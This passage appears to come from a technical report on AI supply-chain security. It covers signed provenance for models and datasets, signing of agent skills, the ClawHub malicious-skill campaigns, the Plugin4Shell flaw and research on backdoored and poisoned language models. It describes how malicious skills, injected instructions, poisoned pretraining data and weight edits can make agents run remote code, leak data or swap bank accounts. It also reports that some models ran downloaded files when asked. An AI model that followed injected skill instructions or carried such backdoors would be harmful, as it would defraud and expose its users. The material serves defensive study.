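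A bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, is one way to record dependencies. Companies already use these lists for software, mainly to find components with known security holes or unsuitable licences. For a model, the list can name the datasets, the base model (the model that training started from) and the software. The two main standard formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients list on a food packet, and provenance to the hygiene rules that make the list credible.

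Sharif (2026) objects in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. A publisher can partly fix this by signing the description, but users would still rely on the publisher to have included everything.

Datasets can have their own signed records. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard best known for labelling the origin of photographs and videos. C2PA normally embeds its signed manifest in the media file, but common dataset formats don't support this, so the guidance puts the manifest in a separate file that points to the dataset.

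### A chain from the data to the answer

Sharif's own draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which expired on 2 October 2026 without becoming a standard, is more ambitious. It describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, an optional quantized copy, the deployment on a provider's machines and each model answer. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data.

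The training-data record represents a huge collection of documents with one short value. The provider computes the digest of every document, combines the digests pair by pair in a Merkle tree (the structure that Sentry uses for weights) and signs the final digest, the root. To prove later that the collection contains a certain document, the provider supplies the digests needed to recompute the root from that document, one for each level of the tree where digests were paired. An auditor repeats the hashing and checks that it ends in the signed root, without seeing the other documents. The draft's example has 15 million documents. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, the proof needs at most 24 digests of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

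The record also has fields for licensing and for screening against poisoned data (documents planted to change what a model learns). In Sharif's example, the provider claims in these fields that all the data are licensed and that a statistical test flagged no documents. Sharif counts false claims about data among the threats that the framework should address, but the provider's signature on these two claims is no evidence that they are true.

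Sharif mentions fine-tuning as a stage in a model's life, but the chain's weights record has no field for a base model, the training code or settings such as the number of passes through the data. It identifies the training run only by a name. SLSA's format can record all of these. Every signature in the draft also uses P-256, one of the elliptic curves in doubt since December 2026. Sharif had planned to add post-quantum signatures in a later version.

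*Position*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that open models have a supply-chain problem because an attacker can replace a model with malware, and a publisher can train one with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned or restricted data. Some of these risks have already led to real attacks. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore, rather than a new framework, to sign their models and prove properties of their datasets.

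A novelist, for example, might want proof that a model was not trained on a particular book. The Merkle tree in Sharif's draft cannot provide this because it can only prove that a document is present. Zero-knowledge sets, another cryptographic structure, can prove either presence or absence without revealing the rest of the collection, which suits companies that treat their training data as a trade secret. But the proof applies only to the collection the publisher committed to, which may not be the one it used for training.

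### Who vouches for what

Suppose Larkfield fine-tuned an existing model on invoices and published a full record of the run. Most of the entries would come from Larkfield:

| Entry | Who vouches for it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the finished weights | Larkfield | Everything, by hashing the download |
| Digest of the base model | Larkfield | That the digest belongs to a model which its original publisher signed, but not that Larkfield started from it |
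| How the base model was made | Its original publisher | Only what that publisher disclosed |
| Training code and settings | Larkfield | What the code does, if it is public, but not that Larkfield ran it |
| Digest of the training data | Larkfield | That a copy of the data matches, if Larkfield shares one |
| "All data are licensed" | Larkfield, or an auditor | The licences, given access to the data |
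| "Screening flagged no documents" | Whoever ran the screening | The same result, given the data and the test |

GitHub, a company separate from the producer, supplied the identity behind the TanStack packages' provenance. A company that trains a model on its own machines is both the producer and the build platform. It can still separate the two roles internally so that the team training the model cannot edit the record. This would protect against a dishonest employee but would not protect users against a dishonest company, a case SLSA excludes. Trusted hardware, which signs a report of the software it is running, could put some of the record beyond the company's control, but it could not establish whether the data were suitable.

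The base model raises the problem of transitive trust again. Excellent provenance for Larkfield's fine-tuning would give users no information about how somebody else trained the base model, even though nearly everything the model can do may come from that training. Spoczynski and Melara note that different organisations often create, fine-tune and run a model, and that schemes in which they all sign become complicated quickly. They also write that current approaches cannot efficiently bind attestations about training data to the resulting models. A publisher can put the digest of the data record into the model's record, as Sharif proposes, but users would still have only the publisher's claim that the two belong together.

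Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks attestations before an artifact can enter a company's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems. It would stop models with missing or mismatched records and apply the same rules to every team. Larkfield's model would pass if its records were complete and matched the model, even if Larkfield had written false information in them.

### What the digest of a dataset fixes

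Suppose Larkfield declares a training set of 10,000 invoices and signs the set's Merkle root. It then cannot swap one invoice for another without changing the root, and it can prove to an auditor that any one of the 10,000 is in the declared set.

Suppose Larkfield also trained on 200 confidential contracts and left them out of the declaration. The root would still be correct for the 10,000 invoices, and every proof of presence would still work. With a zero-knowledge set, Larkfield could also produce a valid proof that a particular contract is absent from the declared data. The signed records would not reveal the omission. An outsider with the full recipe could try to repeat the training from the declared data and compare the weights, but only if the training is repeatable.

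The declared invoices may not be harmless either. If someone had planted a few to give the model a backdoor, their digests would be as valid as the others. A user could not detect them from the root, and the published screening result would be only as reliable as the screening method. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model, regardless of the model's size. In a collection of 15 million documents, that is one in 60,000.

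The digest is more useful once an auditor knows which documents to look for. If researchers discover next year that a public collection of invoices contains planted documents, the auditor can ask whether Larkfield declared any of them. A plain Merkle tree lets Larkfield prove only that a document was declared. If the digest uses a structure that can also prove absence, Larkfield has to answer either way, and it can't quietly remove the documents from a declaration it has already signed and published.

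## Signatures on agent skills and plugins

Larkfield's invoice skill is a few pages of text and some short scripts, all of which a careful user could read in an hour. But a skill can act on the user's files and accounts, so a bad one can do damage as soon as an agent uses it.

### What a package holds

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

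A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other material. At first the agent loads only the name and description. If a request seems to match them, it loads the instructions, then opens the other files as needed.

A plugin is a larger package that can combine skills with settings for connecting to outside tools. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0.

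Suppose Larkfield signed only SKILL.md, which tells the agent to run a script called extract.py on each invoice. Anyone who replaced extract.py would change what the agent does without touching the signed file. Changing a reference document could also change what the agent does, because the format has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and an agent may follow an instruction it finds there. The signature therefore has to cover the whole folder.

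### NVIDIA's pipeline

NVIDIA publishes "verified" skills that teach agents to use its products. Each stage of the process answers a different question, as NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out:

| Stage | Question | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Security scan | Does the skill look safe to run? | Scan report |
| Overlap check | Does the catalogue already have a skill for this? | Report on similar skills |
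| Live evaluation | Does an agent do better with the skill? | Benchmark report |
| Skill card | What does the skill do, and who owns it? | A document that the author writes and others review |
| Signature | Is this the folder that NVIDIA reviewed? | Signature file |

NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, checks for ordinary software risks, such as vulnerable components and scripts that read passwords. It also checks for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and what its files do. The author must fix any high-risk finding or record why it is acceptable, so a signed skill may still carry known, accepted risks.

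The overlap check keeps the same capability from entering the catalogue twice under different names.

In the live evaluation, an agent attempts a set of tasks in an isolated environment, once with the skill and once without. The difference in its scores is the skill's contribution. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* explains that a skill can be safe, well documented and correctly signed without improving an agent's performance. NVIDIA considers such a skill not ready for release, however well it scores on security. The skill's author supplies the tasks, though, so the result depends partly on how demanding they are.

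NVIDIA announced its verified skills before this stage was in place. It has since published its first results for more than 300 skills, each tested in two harnesses. A harness is the program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

The skill card records the owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. The signature comes last and uses the same OMS format as model signatures. It covers every file in the folder except itself, so if the card and the benchmark report are in the folder, nobody can alter them unnoticed.

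NVIDIA's signature on an agent skill proves only that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The signature also doesn't prove that the scanner read every signed file, because the pipeline's scan skips some parts of the folder, including the evaluation files.

### Files that nobody signed

The signing tool's option to ignore unsigned files is riskier for skills than for models. An unsigned file in a model's folder may never be used, but an agent working in a skill's folder might run such a file or follow instructions in it.

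NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned files. Strict verification rejects any folder that contains them. But both example commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its verified skills include the option to ignore unsigned files. A developer who copies these commands gets the weaker check and sees the same success message whether or not someone has added a file.

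NVIDIA also tells users to download its certificate from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. As with its model catalogue, an intruder who controlled the repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together.

### Why the same package can behave differently

A script does the same thing every time if its inputs and environment are the same. The effect of the instructions in SKILL.md is less predictable because a model has to interpret them. If Larkfield writes "file each invoice under the right supplier", two models may file the same invoice differently when it names both a supplier and its parent company.

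In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 87 tasks with three models, each in three harnesses, with and without the skills supplied for the task. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some model-harness combinations and hurt others. The run records showed that a recommended procedure could hinder an agent that struggled to carry it out or adapt it.

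*SkVM* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 on a scheduling task in one harness and 0 in another with the same skill. Malicious skills also succeed more often on some agents than others. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* cites a test of 2,826 such skills in which about 96% of attacks succeeded on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

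A skill's permissions also affect what it can do. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's API but can run with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added ways to restrict access to files and the network. In August, Red Hat (2026) warned that every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's permissions. A skill can call a script that connects to an outside server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

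A skill's safety can also depend on which other packages are installed. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) drew up ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. On their own, 651 of the skills matched none of the ten. An automated scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

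Most of these were false alarms. The scanner relied on text patterns, and a person's review of 200 sampled matches implied that about 18% of all matches were real risks. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, based on a further assumption about how matches overlap. They also assume that an agent can use all its skills in one session with no isolation between them.

They then tested whether models would act on such a combination when asked to download and run a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the choice of model matters more strongly than the claim that pairs of skills cause harm.

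A skill can tell the agent to fetch a web page every time it runs. The signature covers the page's address but not its contents, which can change after signing.

### ClawHub in 2026

Attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, soon after the marketplace opened. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. It named the campaign ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that Koi later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Li and colleagues cite at least 1,184 for what appears to be the same campaign. Bitdefender, another security company, estimated that 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. These figures come from different dates and samples, so they can't be combined into a single rate.

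ClawHub responded by sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. It also added ClawScan, which uses an AI model to evaluate the evidence and label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. In June, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would also run SkillSpector and attach a skill card to every skill. SkillSpector's findings do not block a skill by themselves.

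Between February and May, before SkillSpector arrived, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two skills posed as assistants for financial traders and led to software that steals data from Macs.
- One skill hid malware in a file so large that scanners skipped it. The security company JFrog had reported it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
- One skill, money-radar, claimed to compare banks and brokers but steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission.
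- One skill had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token before everyone else and profit when outsiders bought it.

OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42's findings show that the screening missed both conventional malware and newer kinds of fraud, but not how often it failed, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. Money-radar is also an example of content fetched at run time. Its instructions made the agent download a list of products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill.

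Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, about half. But only one scanner flagged 82% of those, and all three flagged just 468 skills (0.69% of the total). SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, compared with 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in code and text.

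Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal detects known malware, while SkillSpector flags broad powers that may be legitimate. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's disk can get SkillSpector's highest risk score and still deserve a clean verdict.

However, one of the study's contrasts is weaker than it looks. Koc and colleagues report that, of the 206 skills ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%, which they take as evidence that the two tools specialise. But SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 and flagged all of them, so the figures don't show how many of the other 192 it would have flagged. The malicious labels came almost entirely from GPT-5.5, not from human reviewers, so they can't establish which scanner was right.

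At the end of May, ClawHub had not implemented signing, which Koc and colleagues list only as a proposed last step.

### Plugin4Shell

Companies that distrust the latest version of a plugin can pin the plugin to a specific version. Git, which most developers use to track versions of code, identifies each saved version by a commit hash, a digest of its contents and history. A marketplace reviews one version and lists its hash, and the agent should then install that version even if the plugin's owner later changes the code.

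On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check whether they had received the plugin version they asked for. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could get different code installed while the agent still reported the approved version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

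AIR had told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

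The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code didn't mention the problem, so a company that read them to decide whether to update would have seen no reason to hurry.

AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, calls this flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to reconcile with the malicious skills on ClawHub months earlier. But the flaw itself is well supported, since two vendors changed their software in response.

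The agents used the hash to request a version but never checked the downloaded files against it. The remedy is to make that check, as a user does after downloading a model. AIR argues that only the agent can do this reliably, because the marketplace does not control installation.

### What a publisher's signature would have stopped

Plugin4Shell was a way to defeat the usual protection against hijacked repositories, a problem that AIR had already documented. It had earlier reported that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. A publisher's signature could have helped there. In most of the ClawHub cases it would have made no difference:

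| Case | Would a publisher's signature have stopped it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills in ClawHavoc and Unit 42's report | No | The publishers could have signed their own malicious files |
| Product links in money-radar | No | The links came from a website and were not in the skill |
| Takeover of a skill's repository | Yes, if the agent insists on the original publisher's key | The attacker controls the repository but not the key |
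| Plugin4Shell, used by an outsider who took over a repository | Yes, on the same condition | The replacement code would have no valid signature |
| Plugin4Shell, used by the plugin's real owner | No | The owner has the key and can sign the replacement |

Whether a signature protects against a takeover depends on where the publisher keeps the key. With keyless signing, an attacker who has taken over the publisher's GitHub account or automated job may be able to sign as the publisher. The TanStack and Red Hat attackers obtained valid provenance in a similar way.

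A signature from the reviewer would also protect against a dishonest owner. If a marketplace signed each folder after reviewing it, and the agent checked the installed folder against that signature, neither an outsider nor the owner could substitute other code without the marketplace's key. The protection would still depend on the quality of the review, and a reviewer could approve money-radar without seeing the list it will fetch next month.

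Signatures could also make bans more effective. If ClawHub required each publisher to sign with a verified identity, a banned publisher would need a new verified identity to return, instead of just opening another free, anonymous account.

### Checking what a skill may do

A manifest could list what a skill is allowed to do as well as which files it contains. Larkfield might declare that its skill reads and writes files in the invoice folder and never uses the network. Li and colleagues note that the present standard does not require the agent to enforce such a declaration. In ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI closed in 2024, a plugin could perform only the operations its manifest declared.

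Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a signed manifest with a list of capabilities and one of four verification levels. The level determines how often the agent's runtime, the software that carries out its actions, must ask a person before doing something irreversible:

| Level | Evidence | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None, even if the skill has a valid signature | Every irreversible action |
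| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list | Irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | As for "declared" |
| Formal | A proof that software can check | As for "declared" |

Metere argues that people who have to approve every action soon approve everything without reading, and that verification is useful because it reduces the number of approval requests. The scheme assumes that no attacker has compromised the signing key, the runtime or its log storage.

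The adversarial test puts a skill in a folder of sample files with agents instructed to behave destructively. The runtime logs every irreversible action it approves and carries out. Afterwards the tester compares the log with the changes to the files, and the skill passes only if every change matches a log entry and every log entry matches a change.

In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that Metere had planted and raised no false alarms. The faults were all of the four types that the comparison catches by definition, such as a change with no log entry, so the result shows that the method works as specified, but not how often real malicious skills would fail it. Metere acknowledges that the comparison covers only the action and its target. Larkfield's skill would pass if it wrote the wrong amounts in a ledger it had permission to edit, or if it leaked confidential data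 without changing a file.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tries to supply the proof for the top level. The aim is to show that, in every session,

capabilities used ⊆ capabilities declared

The method treats scripts and the model separately. For each script, an analyser reads the code without running it and works out the largest set of effects the script could have. If a script builds new commands as it runs, the analyser assumes the script could do anything, and the skill can't reach the top level. Nobody can analyse a language model's behaviour in this way, so Metere doesn't predict it and instead has the runtime block any tool call that needs an undeclared capability.

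This division is sensible and doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it assumes that the runtime intercepts every tool call and that the analyser never misses an effect. The second assumption is doubtful because the released implementation looks for known patterns in the code. Metere's definition also counts calls that the runtime refuses, and nothing stops a model from requesting an undeclared capability. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that the runtime will not carry out such a request, which is what matters most to users.

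A third step searches for any sequence of calls that would make the log differ from what happened. With d declared capabilities and sequences of K calls, there are (d + 1)^K cases to check. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million cases, which a computer can manage. But Metere gives about 100 calls as the typical length to cover, which makes roughly 10¹⁰⁴ cases. The released program checks cases one by one, so it can't search that far. For longer sessions, the scheme relies on comparing the log with the actual changes while the agent is running.

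Even a perfect proof for each skill would not rule out harmful combinations of skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents *SkillFortify*, a tool that checks that a skill can do what it claims and nothing more. Its developers argue that if two skills each stay within their declared capabilities, the pair stays within the two lists combined. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because the combined capabilities can themselves be dangerous. If Larkfield's skill can read invoices and another can send email, both as declared, an agent with both skills can email the invoices to a stranger. Wang and colleagues propose checking the whole set of skills whenever the user installs a new one. Their checker takes less than a millisecond, but it detects only the ten combinations they have forbidden.

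## What is known about behaviour once the bytes are verified

Larkfield's user now has weights that match a signed manifest and a runtime that limits what an agent built on them can do, but still doesn't know how the model will behave within those limits. With ordinary software, an expert could look for the answer in the source code.

### Why nobody can read the weights

Source code specifies what a program does and when. If a payroll program pays one account double, a reviewer can usually find the line responsible, unless a compiler added the behaviour later. A model's training code is also readable, but it only describes how to adjust the weights. The model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights acting together, and no single weight represents an instruction such as "pay this account double".

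Researchers can trace some behaviours inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines versions of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, with a harmless backdoor in which certain trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They found that the backdoor reused the model's ordinary language components instead of forming a separate hidden circuit, and that switching off selected features suppressed it. But they already knew the trigger and the behaviour, and someone without that knowledge would have no reason to suspect a component for writing French in a bilingual model.

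Model hubs scan uploads, mainly for files that run malicious code when loaded. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that neither these scanners nor safer file formats examine what a model does when it runs. It adds that nothing can, because a hidden rule in the weights is "indistinguishable from any other capability until the triggering context appears".

Some backdoors leave marks in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers made by editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that agents built on frontier models could spot the anomalous edits. The method needs no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). A backdoor that the model learned in training, alongside the rest of its behaviour, may leave no such obvious mark.

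### A signed test result

The usual way to learn about a model's behaviour is to run it. A tester can bind the result to the model with a property claim, the third kind in CoSAI's list. Suppose an invented auditor, Harrow, tests whether Larkfield's model ever copies the wrong bank account from an invoice. Its attestation might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Digest 91f3 |
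| Test set | 3,000 invoices, digest c240 |
| Settings | Version of the software that ran the model, sampling settings, length limit |
| Result | 0 wrong accounts |
| Signer and date | Harrow, 1 December 2026 |

A model usually has several files, so CoSAI suggests computing one root digest over the whole manifest. Other documents can cite that digest. A company can write a deployment policy that admits a model only if a tester it trusts has signed a high enough score for it.

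As with any attestation, Harrow can't easily disown the result, and nobody can attach it to a different model, such as a fine-tuned or quantized copy.

The attestation should include the settings because the same weights can score differently under different settings. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, retested a small model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The published score was 48.1%, but Mendoza-Smith measured 51.5%, and 50.8% with an older release of the software that runs the model. If an attestation gives only the score, a reader can't tell whether a difference of this size comes from the settings or from a false claim.

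### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Harrow found no failures in 3,000 tests, but the true failure rate needn't be zero. Call it p. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, Harrow finds the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The bound is therefore about 0.1%. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three, 3/n, where n is the number of clean tests. A company that processes a million invoices a year could still see up to about 1,000 wrong accounts. Harrow would need about three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one in a million.

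The calculation also assumes that the invoices in use resemble those in the test. If Harrow tested only English invoices, the bound doesn't apply to Polish ones. If it made 3,000 invoices from ten templates, it has far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

Now suppose the model has a backdoor. Whenever an invoice contains a particular ten-character reference, the model substitutes the attacker's bank account. None of Harrow's invoices contains the reference:

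| | Clean model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in Harrow's 3,000 tests | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate on invoices with the reference | 0% | 100% |

Both models produce the same test result, so the result is no evidence about which one Harrow has. The 0.1% bound remains correct for ordinary invoices, but an attacker can put the reference on as many invoices as they like.

Harrow could try to guess the reference. Ten characters, each a letter or a digit, allow 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possibilities, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 116 years. But Harrow wouldn't know that the trigger was a ten-character reference, or that there was a trigger at all.

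Testing is more likely to expose a backdoor if ordinary queries sometimes trigger it by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each configuration of its backdoored agents on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 ordinary ones. The backdoors fired on more than 94% of triggered queries in all configurations. They also fired on about 1% of ordinary queries when the trigger was a single word, and on 0.1% when it combined five words. At 0.1%, a tester who ran 3,000 ordinary queries would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. The tester would have to be watching for leaked data to notice, because the models' scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%.

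### A repair with a second behaviour

Mendoza-Smith's main experiment examined a case where the recipient can measure the exact improvement they asked for. In earlier work, GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing new values directly into its weights. The repair changed 130,188 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and greatly improved the model's mathematics. A recipient might trust such a repair because it is small and its benefit is easy to confirm.

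Mendoza-Smith made a second version that changed no weights beyond those 130,188. It kept the mathematical gain but also made the model begin its answer with a harmless marker phrase whenever the prompt ended with a particular tag.

| Test | Original model | Honest repair | Repair with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 7.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), problems solved | Not tested | 892 of 1,319 | 905 of 1,319 |
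| Marker on prompts with the tag | Not tested | None | 268 of 283 |
| Marker on the same prompts without the tag | Not tested | None | 0 of 283 |

The marker also never appeared in 2,000 MATH-500 answers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its rate, but the answers aren't fully independent because they are four attempts at each of 500 problems. Counting only the 500 problems gives a bound of 0.6%. Both bounds are reasonable only for prompts without the tag, since the rate with the tag was 94.7%.

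The trigger was less exact on a second set of prompts, where the marker appeared once in 284 prompts without a tag and 17 times in 284 prompts with a similar tag. A tester who tried similar tags could have noticed something odd. The repair may also have weakened instruction following. Mendoza-Smith had set a limit of five percentage points for any such loss, and the data could not rule out a loss of up to 7.6 points.

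Three more versions, made with a recipe fixed in advance, gave similar results for less than $10 each. The whole experiment used a very small model, and Mendoza-Smith computed the changes by numerical optimisation rather than asking a language model to write them. The experiment shows that a useful repair can hide a second behaviour, but it does not show that AI systems insert one unprompted.

A dishonest repairer could sign the altered model along with a true statement that it scores 50.5% on MATH-500, and both signatures would verify.

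### Poisoned data and checkpoints

A publisher can also sign a backdoored model in good faith, because the backdoor may have come from the training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by poisoning 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into command-line agents with three further stages of training on clean data. A certain word in a file path was meant to make the agents produce a command that would run a script from a remote server.

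The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more susceptible. The agent built on the largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of triggered prompts and had a false-trigger rate of 0.0% on ordinary requests.

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command. If the responses are independent, the average rate for a single response could be anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%. Even 8% would be serious in an agent that people use all day, because about one in 12 triggered runs would produce a dangerous command.

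Attackers can also target the later stages. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A developer who starts from such a checkpoint may verify its digest correctly and still carry the poisoning into a new model.

Screening training data helps only against problems the screen can detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found in small models that adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of poisoned data.

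### Looking for the backdoor itself

Starting in 2020, TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, spent several years on a more direct approach. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In each round the organisers, who included NIST, prepared models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, malware detection and language models.

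The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models and with a reference set of similar models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that would set off a backdoor. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

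The organisers score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the main language-model round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1, but the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The effect was small in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in score was less than 0.05. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker might be content with a backdoor that works only half the time.

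The organisers also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether a backdoor is firing. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the median score of the best probe was 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce their output straight after the trigger, but 0.865 if the output could come anywhere later. The organisers trained these probes on prompts that contained the real trigger, which somebody who downloads a model doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites other experiments in which probes scored above 0.99 without any examples of the trigger, but cautions that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not give the same signal.

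False alarms were a persistent problem for TrojAI. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. The report calls such shortcuts "natural trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but the publisher may have done nothing wrong.

The programme's results suggest that detectors can do very well on backdoors like the ones they were built for and much worse on others. The broader claim in the executive summary, that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores in a language-model round. The programme did not evaluate agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its scores provide little evidence about the systems most people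 now use.

Later detectors have improved on this in some respects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. By the calculation Harrow used, zero false alarms on 13 models rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

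A detector can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that becomes hostile when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an auditor narrow the search for the trigger.

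### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may never catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that runs in a feasible amount of time. Their two main results differ in what the tester can see.

If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, the result applies to any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The trigger is in effect a valid signature hidden in the input, so a tester without the attacker's key would have to forge a signature to find one. The doubts about elliptic curves since December 2026 don't undermine this, because the proof works with any secure signature scheme.

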